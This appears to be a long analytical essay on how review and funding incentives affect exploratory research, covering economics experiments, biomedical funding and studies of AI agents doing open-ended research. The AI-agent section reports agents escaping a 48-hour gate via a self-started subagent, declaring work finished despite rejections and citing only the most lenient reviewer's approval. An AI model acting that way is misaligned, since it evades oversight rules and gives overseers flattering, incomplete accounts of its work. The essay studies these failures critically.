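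Players with and without the threat got the same feedback after every round, so the threat, not the feedback, explains the difference. The group that explored most had constant feedback and nothing to lose in the first half. The fixed-wage group also had nothing to lose but explored less and less carefully. Only 55% of its members kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. Removing every consequence is therefore not the best way to encourage exploration.

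The threat's effect depends on whether players can meet the target without exploring. Players had to earn 800 francs, the game's currency, in the first ten rounds, and they could do that with the manager's recipe. Ederer and Manso say that their prediction depends crucially on this. If the recipe could not have earned 800 francs, the same threat might well have led players to try other strategies. If the specialist promised to stop her agent unless accuracy had risen by the first evening, she would be setting the same kind of target, because the contrast correction alone would be enough to meet it.

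The payment for players whose game ended early was 250 francs, or $2.50. When this payment was offered, players made more of their early choices outside the business district, but the evidence that it helped them find the school is weaker. The last column of the table leaves out players whose game had already ended. When Ederer and Manso counted every player's location after ten rounds, the threat of ending the game early was still clearly harmful, but the payment made no significant difference.

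Average profits in the first ten rounds were similar under the three schemes without a threat, so a reviewer comparing them after round ten would have seen little reason to prefer one scheme over another. The players paid only for late results then earned more, and over the whole game they averaged 111 francs a round, compared with 96 for those paid for every round.

Players might also have taken a pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 more people the two profit-sharing schemes that had no threat and assigned each person one of them by die roll. Of those paid only for late results, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of the others. Ederer and Manso did not run this check on the threat, which players could reasonably have read as advice to stick with the recipe.

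The experiment lasted about an hour, players earned $24 on average, and the designers had made sure that a better location existed. Scientists deciding whether to abandon a safe topic have much more to lose and no assurance that a better one exists. Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 players in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The replication was still under way in March 2026, and only the Shanghai part includes the threat.

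### Biologists with long horizons

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect in real careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US research organisation, usually appoints biologists for five years and lets them change projects freely. If it does not renew an appointment, it funds the scientist for two more years while they look for other money. The standard NIH grant typically lasts three years and pays for a defined project, and the money stops if reviewers do not renew it.

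The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Those prizes were too small to fund a laboratory, so the winners still needed grants from the NIH and elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most cited 1% in the life sciences by 97%. The appointment also raised the number of "flops", papers that ranked below the scientist's least-cited earlier work, by 35%. One would expect more great successes and more failures from people taking bigger risks. HHMI scientists also moved further from their old topics, judging by the keywords on their papers.

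HHMI's scientists already had stronger records than the prize winners before appointment, with an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% compared with 3.7, so a simple comparison of the two groups could mislead. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used each scientist's publications, funding, type of laboratory, sex and career stage to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled HHMI's choices. They dropped four HHMI scientists whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners who had very little chance of appointment. They also compared how much each person's output changed, which removes the effect of any constant difference in talent.

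That accounts for differences that are visible in the record or fixed over time. But a committee may also recognise people who are about to do something remarkable, and no adjustment based on past papers can remove that bias. The output of HHMI's scientists was already unusually high in the years just before their appointments.

Azoulay and colleagues answer that a committee good at spotting rising stars would not produce more flops. The argument is clever, but it depends on their least secure result. The raw averages are almost identical, at 3.48 flops per HHMI scientist and 3.45 per prize winner, so the 35% difference appears only after adjustment. For the kind of scientist HHMI appoints, the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Another measure of failure, the number of papers in the bottom quarter for citations, does not differ significantly between the groups.

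The two groups also had different resources. HHMI's research budgets were lavish, and its scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than those funded by the NIH. The appointment brings prestige too. Grant's *The HHMI Bump* reports that papers scientists published just before joining HHMI received 12% more citations than expected. This can inflate the count of top papers by more than 12%, since a paper just below the cutoff needs few extra citations to cross it, but it probably doesn't explain a near doubling. The blog Nintil calls the overall effect "perhaps too good to be true", which seems a fair warning about its size, but less so about its direction.

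### HHMI also ends appointments

HHMI reviews its scientists and removes many of them, although people often cite this study as a case for leaving scientists alone. It ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% of the remaining ones after the second, so about four in ten scientists lost their place within two terms. ARPA-E reviews its projects quarterly and had stopped only about 6% of them, though these projects are much shorter than two HHMI terms. How often a funder reviews work is therefore a poor guide to how likely the review is to end it.

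HHMI differs from the NIH mainly in when it puts pressure on scientists and what it evaluates. At the first review, publications had no measurable effect on whether a scientist was renewed. At the second, each additional paper in the top 1% raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points. These estimates come from only 71 scientists, but they fit HHMI's reputation for a lenient first review. For each review, scientists submit five papers they choose and a short plan for the next five years, then defend their work before a panel of eminent outsiders. They also present their research to one another at annual meetings. Azoulay and colleagues describe the NIH's feedback as much more limited, with nothing meaningful between applications.

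HHMI scientists therefore got more advice than NIH grantees, and the threat of losing their funding was further off. The study doesn't show whether the advice, the later threat, the money or the freedom to change projects mattered. Even a lenient review seems to make some people cautious if it can end their funding. When Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former HHMI scientists about changing direction, some said they had waited until after their first renewal.

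The HHMI scientists also took four or five years to pull clearly ahead. For about three years after appointment, they and the reweighted prize winners published at similar rates, and the prize winners may even have been slightly ahead on highly cited papers. A funder who judged the programme on publications at the end of a three-year grant would have concluded that it made no difference.

### Evidence that complicates the picture

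If reviewers are harder on risky work, researchers have good reason to fear a review that can end their project. A seminar abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022) describes a comparison of NIH grants on four measures of risk. Grants in the riskiest tenth were renewed between 12% and 24% less often than those in the safest tenth, after adjusting for the investigator, the grant and the institution. Even a reviewer who judges results fairly will renew fewer risky projects, because they fail more often. Whether or not reviewers are biased, a scientist choosing what to work on next faces lower odds of renewal for risky work.

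HHMI's scientists also received worse scores than the prize winners when they applied to the NIH. From 2003 to 2008, their applications averaged 178, compared with 162 for the prize winners, on a scale from 100 (best) to 500 (worst). Azoulay and colleagues suggest that NIH panels discourage exploration, but acknowledge that scientists with HHMI money may have put less work into these applications.

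If the next review makes scientists cautious, postponing it should make them bolder. Myers and Tham (2023) tested this in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, a national survey of academic researchers. They offered each participant an imaginary grant of random size and length and asked how it would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Nature, reporting on what seems to be the same survey, says professors valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length. On a five-year grant of $1 million, they would value 18 extra days at roughly $2,500. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies how science is funded, told Nature that he did not know what to make of how little the professors' answers changed.

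This counts against the simple view that longer gaps between reviews make researchers take more risks. It fits better with Manso's point that a promise has to cover the whole period in which a researcher could suffer for an early failure. An untenured scientist with a longer grant still faces a tenure decision, and may lose their job if the project fails. Myers and Tham conclude that job security and long grants work best together. However, their participants were describing what they would do with hypothetical grants, and people may misjudge how a real deadline would affect them.

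An advisory review can also feel like a terminating one. The people who heard reports from Hicks and Foster's student would also judge his doctorate. In the lemonade game, the feedback came from a computer, so players had no reviewer's opinion of them to worry about. Nobody has shown that advice is equally harmless when it comes from a supervisor who will later decide on a job or a grant.

### What ARPA-E's records can show

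The studies above concern researchers' behaviour, while ARPA-E's internal data reveal more about the people who review them. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make this kind of funding more productive.

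The results of shortened projects would look much the same whether the cuts were wise or foolish. Suppose staff shorten 20 three-year projects to two years, and these produce half as many papers as projects planned for two years from the start. The staff may have correctly spotted weak teams, or the teams may have been sound but slow to start, with their most important experiments planned for the third year. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to know what the shortened projects would have done with the third year, and nobody can observe that once the projects have been cut.

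Averages can also hide the most serious mistakes. If one of the 20 shortened projects would have changed how the world stores electricity, cutting it short would barely affect the average number of papers. The National Academies had only six years of the agency's data and warned that this was too little for firm conclusions. Their report also cites research arguing that, because the results of innovation are so noisy, decisions about it should respond less to performance. On that view, the staff's strong reaction to poor results could as easily be a weakness as a skill.

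These data also don't show whether the teams played safe in anticipation of review. A team that expects trouble after a bad quarter may propose easy milestones from the start, and its record would then look excellent. ARPA-E's practice of revising milestones protects against this to some extent, because a negotiable target is less frightening than the fixed 800-franc target in the lemonade game.

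The power to stop projects early makes funders bolder, as the arithmetic of gates showed, but the threat of being stopped may push the researchers they fund towards the safest route. An agency could end up funding risky projects whose researchers work cautiously. None of these studies measures both effects, so they cannot show which is larger.

### A trial that could settle it

Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, urges new agencies to vary how they operate so that they can later tell what worked. To test scheduled review, a funder could randomly assign researchers to three groups with the same amount and length of funding. The first group would have no review before the end. The second would meet expert reviewers every six months for advice, with a written guarantee that the meetings could not affect its funding. The third would meet the same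 reviewers on the same dates, but the reviewers could stop its work. Comparing the second and third groups would measure the effect of the threat of being stopped, and comparing the first and second would measure the effect of the advice.

The funder should record which projects people choose before anyone knows how they turn out, and have outsiders rate how risky those choices are. Otherwise a safe project that succeeded by luck could be mistaken for a bold one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² people in each group. If the threat cuts the share choosing a risky project from 50% to 35%, that means about 170 per group. Detecting a doubling in the rate of breakthroughs, from one in 100 to two in 100, would take about 2,300 per group. HHMI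 appointed only 73 of the scientists in Azoulay and colleagues' study over three years, so a funder could realistically measure the effect on choices but hardly the effect on breakthroughs.

The trial could also measure how often reviewers stop the wrong projects. The funder would randomly choose a third of the projects that reviewers voted to stop and let them continue, without telling the teams about the vote. If almost none of these succeeded, the reviewers' judgement would deserve more trust. If many did, the cuts that look sensible in ARPA-E's data might be ending some of the agency's best projects.

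The trial should also vary the gap between reviews. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* suggests that a string of shorter grants with milestones could give the benefits of long funding, provided that the first milestone falls late enough for the field. Researchers will not propose work that cannot reach its first milestone in time, so choosing how long to fund them becomes a matter of choosing how far apart to set the milestones. The HHMI results suggest that for ambitious biology the first serious judgement should come after at least four or five years. The equivalent for an AI agent is probably hours or days, but it depends on what the agent does when nobody interrupts it, so nobody can work it out by scaling down a biologist's career.

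## Whether AI agents stay with a difficult line of research

In the closest study of AI agents left alone with open-ended research, the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had a large budget, a distant deadline, and no grant or tenure decision at stake, so fear of a bad review may not be the only reason researchers play safe. Rules that stop an agent from changing direction seem to help, although the best evidence for them comes from the developers of a system that uses them.

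### Six days on two unpublished questions

That study is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They took the central question from each of two machine-learning papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent, then asked the original researchers to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot find the answer on the web, and the graders have already spent months on the same problem.

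One question was whether a language model's personality traits, such as formality or caution, can be separated, measured and adjusted by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the right answers. The X-ray company could have used a similar alarm before its classifier reached the new hospital.

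Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credit, a separate computing budget, and web access. Each could check its remaining time and money at any time and start subagents to do part of the work. The graders wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the paper on tables 1, a "Strong Reject". The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, and both graders said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents went wrong in deciding which ideas to give up, and when.

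### A gate that the agent could open

In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit too early, so they barred the agent from starting to write its paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. The agent could therefore escape the rule by asking a subagent that it had started itself.

The agent working on personality planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. It tried one method, saw some basic positive results, and settled on it after five hours without testing the other two. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents started with their boldest idea and tested it on small or artificial data. When the test failed, they moved to something safer, so they ended up with their weakest ideas.

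After rejecting its six approaches, the second agent wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's inner workings could beat simpler methods. Nguyen called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap", though he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried really don't work. The agent may have been right to drop each signal, but it had no grounds for dropping the whole idea.

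Each agent could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the paper and a conference review form. Across 15 rounds, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. But it listed these serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They ran follow-up experiments and extra checks, narrowed their claims and added caveats. They never started again with a new approach, although they could have given a fresh subagent the question without the history of failures. One outside tool was much more lenient than the rest, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

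By the original five-day deadline, both agents had reported that they were finished, though their own reviewer still rejected their drafts. Kirgis and colleagues gave them another day. The personality agent used it for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed decisively. The agent had waited to take that risk until it had no time to recover from a failure.

### How much two papers can show

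To check whether the results depended on one model, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent program, Codex. This agent also failed to produce a new contribution, but for a partly different reason. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying one hypothesis after another, and began to test a candidate on a larger scale only after most of the money was gone. A longer minimum exploration time would not have helped, because the agent already explored for most of its run, but with tests too small to be conclusive.

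The evidence comes from five runs: two pilots, the two main runs and the check. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are among the co-authors of the study that reports the results. The agents also knew that graders would use a conference review form. Two of the study's leaders, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They would like people who disagree with them to help run later evaluations.

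These are good reasons to treat the scores loosely, and a blind reviewer might have given a 3 where Nguyen gave a 1. But the scores matter less here than the timing, which comes from the agents' logs, so a grader's bias can't explain why an agent that planned 42 hours of exploration stopped after five. The cause of the early stopping is much less certain. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had committed to an early conclusion.

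The set-up may also have contributed. The agents had to produce a paper and could not hand in a report that the question was still open. Turning six failed attempts into a paper about impossibility was one of the few ways left to finish. A software fault also forced the researchers to restart the agents' sessions, 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory of the work each time.

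### What a weak test leaves open

Whatever the cause, the agents treated a null result from a small test as conclusive. How strongly a null result counts against an effect depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real effect. A test with 40% power misses a real effect 60% of the time.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas, each with a 0.3 chance of being right, so that 300 are right and 700 are wrong. Its tests wrongly show an effect for 5% of the wrong ideas.

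| | Weak test (40% power) | Strong test (90% power) |
|---|---|---|
| Right ideas with a null result | 180 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Wrong ideas with a null result | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Chance that an idea is right after a null result | 180 ÷ 845 = 0.21 | 30 ÷ 695 = 0.04 |
| Chance that an idea is right after a positive result | 120 ÷ 155 = 0.77 | 270 ÷ 305 = 0.89 |

A negative result on the weak test lowers the chance that an idea is right only from 0.3 to 0.21. An idea worth testing at 0.3 is usually still worth a better test at 0.21. An agent that drops ideas that fail the weak test loses 180 of its 300 right ideas, six times as many as it would with a strong test.

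The error grows when an agent generalises from several failures. Suppose it has six separate ideas, each with the same 0.3 chance of being right, and all six fail a weak test. The chance that at least one is right is still 1 − 0.787⁶, or about 0.76, compared with 0.23 if all six had failed a strong test. The agent that concluded no such alarm was possible had tried six approaches with tests its critics considered too weak. On figures like these, its conclusion would be wrong about three times in four.

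An agent can make up for weak tests by repeating them. After five independent null results at 40% power, the chance that the idea is right falls to 0.04, the same as after one strong test. But if the idea is wrong, five tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The tests must also be independent, and five tests on the same hand-picked examples are not, because they share the faults of those examples. Both graders criticised the agents' choice of data.

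Weak tests can also lead an agent to accept an idea too soon. The personality agent stopped exploring because its first method showed promise, and it never tried its two other methods. In the table, almost a quarter of the ideas that pass a weak test are wrong.

A stronger test often takes little extra work. Suppose retraining the X-ray classifier would raise its accuracy at the new hospital from 81% to 86%. If the agent scores each version on a different set of 320 images, it has about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant gain. For a 90% chance, it needs about 1,150 images for each version, or fewer if it scores both on the same images. The specialist's plan already sets aside 2,000 images for this test, so stopping at 320 would save only a few minutes of computing.

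This also limits the rule of starting with the part of a project most likely to fail. The rule saves effort only if a failed test means the idea doesn't work. An agent that begins with its riskiest idea and tests it badly will often discard the idea that mattered most.

### Holding agents to a direction

If agents close lines of work too early, a supervisor can set a rule against it. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested such a rule in Station, a simulated research community they built. Six agents, running on models from three companies, choose their own questions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers the others can read. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent receives one update and gives one response.

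Du and Chung worried that agents without a clear measure of progress would move to whatever was easiest to study, and then argue that it was important. To prevent this, they made one agent the supervisor. Every other agent must send it a proposal and commit to the proposed direction for at least 60 ticks. If an agent asks to change direction sooner because its experiments have failed, the supervisor refuses unless the work has become impossible, for instance because essential software is missing. The supervisor may not run experiments, publish papers or suggest topics, so it has no project of its own to favour.

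The other mechanism is a reflection every 50 ticks, in which each agent has to review its own work as if it were an outside human expert. The prompts include questions such as whether the agent has rejected a whole class of methods after a single run, or whether it keeps switching direction without finding out why its experiments failed. GPT-5.5 writes all the reflections, whichever model the agent normally uses.

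To see whether the agents found anything worthwhile, Du and Chung chose three papers that a leading conference had selected for oral presentation. They gave the agents each paper's research question and materials but withheld its findings and blocked web access. Before the runs, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 claims, and they counted a claim as recovered only if the final report stated it and gave evidence for it. They also ran two other research systems, one of them with three different models, for at least as much experiment time.

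| Task | Withheld findings | Station | Best rival system | Station without supervisor or reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing AI plans ahead | 11 | 75.8% | 19.2% | 57.9% |
| Hidden regularities in a language model's outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 37.0% | – |
| How a small network remembers the past | 10 | 41.9% | 11.1% | – |
| Average | | 62.7% | 20.6% | – |

When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the reflections, the agents recovered about two fewer of the 11 findings. The loss was largest for findings that required an agent to build on its own earlier results. These agents could detect signs of planning inside the game-playing AI, but they often failed to take the harder step of altering those signs to see whether the AI's behaviour changed.

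That fits the idea that commitment helps agents do difficult follow-up work. But the reduced version still recovered three times as much as the best rival system, so most of Station's lead on this task comes from something else, perhaps its mixture of models or its shared library of papers. The rule also changed the agents' behaviour only modestly. Projects lasted an average of 67.0 ticks with the mechanisms and 55.5 without them, so Station's agents were fairly persistent even when they weren't required to commit.

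The ablation removed both mechanisms at once, so the benefit might come entirely from the reflections. It also used one task and three runs of each version. One reflection led an agent to see that its analysis of walls and corridors had little to do with planning, and the agent then applied the same method to the boxes the game-playing AI has to push. Du and Chung report that agents deepened or checked their existing line of work after 71.7% of reflections, but they give no matching figure for agents that did not reflect.

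Station's developers were also testing their own system. A GPT-5.5 agent graded the reports, although an expert who did not know which system had written each one agreed with it on 64 of 66 judgements. The paper behind the ablation task lists a Stephen Chung among its authors, so at least one of Station's developers probably knew that subject very well. Some of the models may also have seen that paper in training, though this would have helped both versions of Station.

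A more basic problem is that the withheld findings came from finished, celebrated papers. People had already found each question productive, and the test gives credit only for the route they took. Persistence is likely to help there. In real research, a supervisor does not know whether a question will be productive, so a commitment period also keeps agents on lines that lead nowhere. Du and Chung found some evidence of this when they asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings. The author gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. Station's supervisor approves almost any complete proposal, so it would have held agents to these low-rated ones too.

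It is also unclear whether longer runs helped. Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100, almost as many as by tick 300. Agents work alone for their first 20 ticks, so an agent can complete only one commitment period by tick 100. If commitment matters, most of its benefit seems to come from the first period.

### One agent, one network and nine interventions

An agent can also be too persistent. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent that spent about ten weeks designing an unusual kind of image-recognition network. The agent tested roughly 100 changes, one at a time, and undid any that didn't beat the best design so far.

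The first change the agent accepted accounted for about four-fifths of its total gain on the first set of images. After 13 experiments, progress almost stopped. The agent then ran 29 more, mostly adjustments to settings, and accepted six of them for an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. It did not recognise that it had exhausted this line of work and moved on only when the researchers stepped in. Their paper lists each intervention.

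| When | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Issued the brief, with the question, constraints, budget and procedure |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of checking on it repeatedly |
| End of phase 1 | Gave it access to published research, required it to ground its ideas in that research, and permitted changes to the code |
| Before phase 2 | Allowed a larger network, set a harder set of images and told it to re-tune its settings |
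| During phase 2 | Pointed out that progress had stalled and asked for structural ideas |
| During phase 2 | Made it read its whole log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold structural hypotheses and a check on novelty, and offered five example directions |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to a standard large test of image recognition |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the project after 18 more hypotheses, two of them successful |

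Such a complete record is rare, and it shows that "autonomous" work can depend heavily on a few well-timed remarks. Safdar and Saadeldin describe these interventions as strategic and say the agent made every tactical decision. However, the agent's phase 3 hypotheses included versions of all five example directions, so the researchers had some influence on the content too. In three of the nine entries, they pushed the agent away from small adjustments. After the first of these, the share of its hypotheses that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%.

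The agent sometimes described the problem accurately without acting on it. Near the end, it wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of design, but its next proposal was another small variation on the current one. After a bold idea failed, it usually kept to small changes until someone prompted it again.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to their own procedure. Keeping only immediate improvements forces any agent to improve in small steps. The agent can't return to an earlier design or combine two ideas that failed separately but might work together. A new mechanism with untuned settings also has to beat a design that the agent has been refining for weeks, so even a good one can easily lose its only trial. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the timid behaviour after bold failures to the model, since the rules allowed another bold attempt.

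The division between procedure and model is presented as a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from one agent, one problem and one run. The change at the end of phase 1 also combined new reading, new permissions and new instructions, so nobody can say which of them mattered.

A simple program can do some of the researchers' prompting. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 automatically scored research tasks. They also had another model improve the software around one agent. After every five saved changes, the new software prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger structural change. On one task the agent responded by rewriting its solution in a faster programming language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The improved software also helped on other tasks of the same kind, but not clearly on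 different ones. The software relied on a score to show when progress had stalled, and the hospital agent would not have one.

### Whether incentives explain it

The architecture agent kept working on an exhausted line of research for 29 experiments, while the agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned promising lines within hours. In both cases, the agents favoured work that gave quick, clear results. Human researchers also do this, and the laboratory and career studies suggest that they do it more when they can be punished for early failure.

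That cause doesn't fit the shadow evaluations well. Nobody could end those runs early, and the agents left money unspent even though Kirgis and colleagues encouraged them to spend it. Economists recommend roughly these conditions for bold human research, so giving an agent still more time and a more lenient reviewer would probably not prevent early closure. The agents may be more like the lemonade-stand players on a fixed wage, who had nothing to lose and still explored less carefully than players with a stake in the later rounds.

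Some of the human evidence still applies to AI agents, because an agent's procedure can work like a pay scheme even if the agent feels nothing. Keeping only immediate improvements resembles paying people for profit in every round, and requiring a finished paper resembles setting a deadline that an unfinished idea cannot meet. Supervisors can change both rules. The effect of the model's training is harder to determine. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks promptly, but none of these studies tested that.

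The remedies for people and agents differ more than the causes. For people, the danger comes from reviewers who can stop the work, and advice alone seems fairly harmless. The agents in the shadow evaluations received a great deal of advice, which led them to run more checks and soften their claims but never to restart the project. A funder can use a gate to end a line of work, whereas Station's supervisor could use a commitment period to keep the researcher from ending it. Evidence that people become cautious when a reviewer can stop them is therefore little reason to reject commitment periods for agents. It is still a good reason not to tell an agent that its run will end unless the first day goes well, since the agent may act on that instruction whether or not anything like fear is involved.

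### An experiment that copies the agent

Experimenters can copy an agent when it is about to drop an idea, change one thing in each copy and see what happens next, which they can't do with a biologist. Li and colleagues did something similar to measure the value of experience. They stopped runs near the midpoint and let one version continue with its notes and memory, while a fresh version started from the same code without them. For six of the seven models, the version with its memory produced the better next result on average. Sometimes, though, its notes carried over a premature conclusion that misled it.

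The same method could separate the explanations for early closure. One copy would continue unchanged, and the others would each differ in one way.

| Possible cause | What changes in the copy | What happens if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads weak tests | A program reports each test's power and the chance that the idea is still right | It keeps more right ideas but still drops wrong ones |
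| It has to deliver a finished paper | It may hand in a log of open questions instead | It tests its ideas for longer |
| Its own notes hold it to an early conclusion | A fresh agent gets the code and data without the notes | It reopens the idea |
| It avoids risk under threat | It learns that no early result can end the run | It tries bolder ideas |

Another copy of the agent could work under a commitment period that an outside program enforces. This would test a remedy rather than a cause. Comparing this copy with the one that sees the power calculation would show whether agents must be held to a line of research or only need better statistics.

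The experimenters would need questions whose answers they know but have not published, and a mix of right and wrong ideas for each. If all the ideas were right, an agent that never dropped one would look best. They should count the right ideas that each copy abandons and the hours it spends on wrong ones. They would need about 94 copies of each kind, or 564 for the six kinds, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of right ideas an agent keeps. At six hours of experiments per copy, that is about 3,400 hours, roughly what Du and Chung's whole study used. Copies of one run share its mistakes, so the copies should come from many runs on different questions.

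Station needs a smaller version of this experiment. Du and Chung could run it with only the supervisor and with only the reflections, and repeat both on questions that people have found unproductive. They describe separate tests of this kind as valuable future work.

Until someone runs these experiments, the specialist can write a commitment period that depends on evidence as well as hours. Her agent could drop an explanation only after a test with a 90% chance of detecting the smallest effect she cares about. If time ran out first, she would decide. The 48-hour gate set no such standard for the tests, and it let the agent's own helper waive the rule. In the hospital task, a simple program could keep a question open until the log contains the size of the test and the effect it could have found. The agent would still choose the data, though, and counting 2,000 images doesn't show whether they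 are the right ones, so someone who knows how the hospital made them would have to check.

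## Whether a reviewer can judge unfinished research, and when to look

The specialist has to check some things herself, such as whether the agent tested the right images. Whether she should look early depends on how much effort each look takes and how much it saves.

Suppose a reviewer needs four hours to judge a final report and 20 minutes to look at unfinished work. If she finds a mistake that would have ruined the run, the agent can fix it at once. Without that early look, she would spend four hours on a worthless report, order a new run and spend another four hours on the next report. Looking early saves her 240 minutes each time it exposes such a mistake, so on average it saves at least as much time as it takes if the chance of exposing one is at least 20 in 240, or one in 12.

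The threshold rises if she can recognise a bad report quickly, and would be a one-in-three chance if that took her an hour. Early looks are therefore most valuable for faults that a finished report hides, such as the missing patients. Catching a fault she would otherwise have missed also stops the company from acting on a wrong explanation.

### When to hold three reviews

In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) work out when an expert should review an agent's work if there is time for only a few reviews. In their model, the agent builds a document in a fixed number of stages. The expert knows what the document should be like, but the agent has only a short description of it. At each review, the expert reads everything so far and gives feedback, which the agent uses to revise the draft before continuing.

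The agent drifts from what the expert wants as it works alone. In the simplest version, the first stage after a review has an error of 1, the next has an error of 2, and so on. A later review removes part of that error, and the revision factor is the share that remains. Later reviews also require more reading, since a review after stage 7 means reading seven stages. The cost ratio compares the effort of reading one stage with the error added by one more stage of working alone. The best schedule minimises the remaining error plus the cost ratio times the number of stages read.

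For example, with ten stages, three reviews, a revision factor of 0.5 and a cost ratio of 1, Luo and Ding's method starts with reviews after stages 1, 2 and 3. It then adds the other seven stages one at a time, putting each where it increases the total least. The table shows how much each extra stage would add.

| Where the extra stage goes | First extra stage | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first review | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
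| Between the first and second reviews | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Between the second and third reviews | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| After the third review | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An extra stage before the first review has a high cost because it makes all three drafts longer. The seven lowest-cost additions cost 1, 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3 and 3. They put one extra stage between the first two reviews, three between the second and third, and three after the third, so the reviews come after stages 1, 3 and 7. With a lower cost ratio for reading, 0.3, the same steps put the reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8.

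| Reviews after stages | Remaining error | Stages read | Total at ratio 1 | Total at ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 | 13 | 11 | 24 | 16.3 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 10.5 | 15 | 25.5 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 29.5 | 6 | 35.5 | 31.3 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 23.2 |
| None | 55 | 0 | 55 | 55 |

Luo and Ding prove that in the best schedule, the gap before each review is at least as long as the gap before the previous one. The two best schedules in the table have gaps of 1, 2 and 4 stages, and of 2, 3 and 3. The stretch after the last review can be any length. A supervisor need not find the exact optimum, because choosing the wrong one of these two schedules adds less than 10% to the total, while leaving all three reviews to the end adds more than 50%.

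The specialist will read the final report in any case, so one of her three reviews has to come after stage 10. At a cost ratio of 1, three schedules tie for the best, all with the other two reviews in the first half of the work: after stages 1 and 4, 1 and 5, or 2 and 5.

### Two experiments without people

Luo and Ding tested five review schedules and a version with no review on two kinds of task. In one, an AI model wrote the related-work sections of 40 published papers from their titles and abstracts, one paragraph per stage. A stronger model stood in for the human, giving feedback after comparing the draft with the real section, and also scored the results. In the other, a model built ten web pages while another model, which could see a hidden design document, stood in for the human and scored the results. Scores run from 1 to 10.

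| Reviews after stages | Related work: score | Related work: tokens of draft read | Web pages: score | Web pages: stages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

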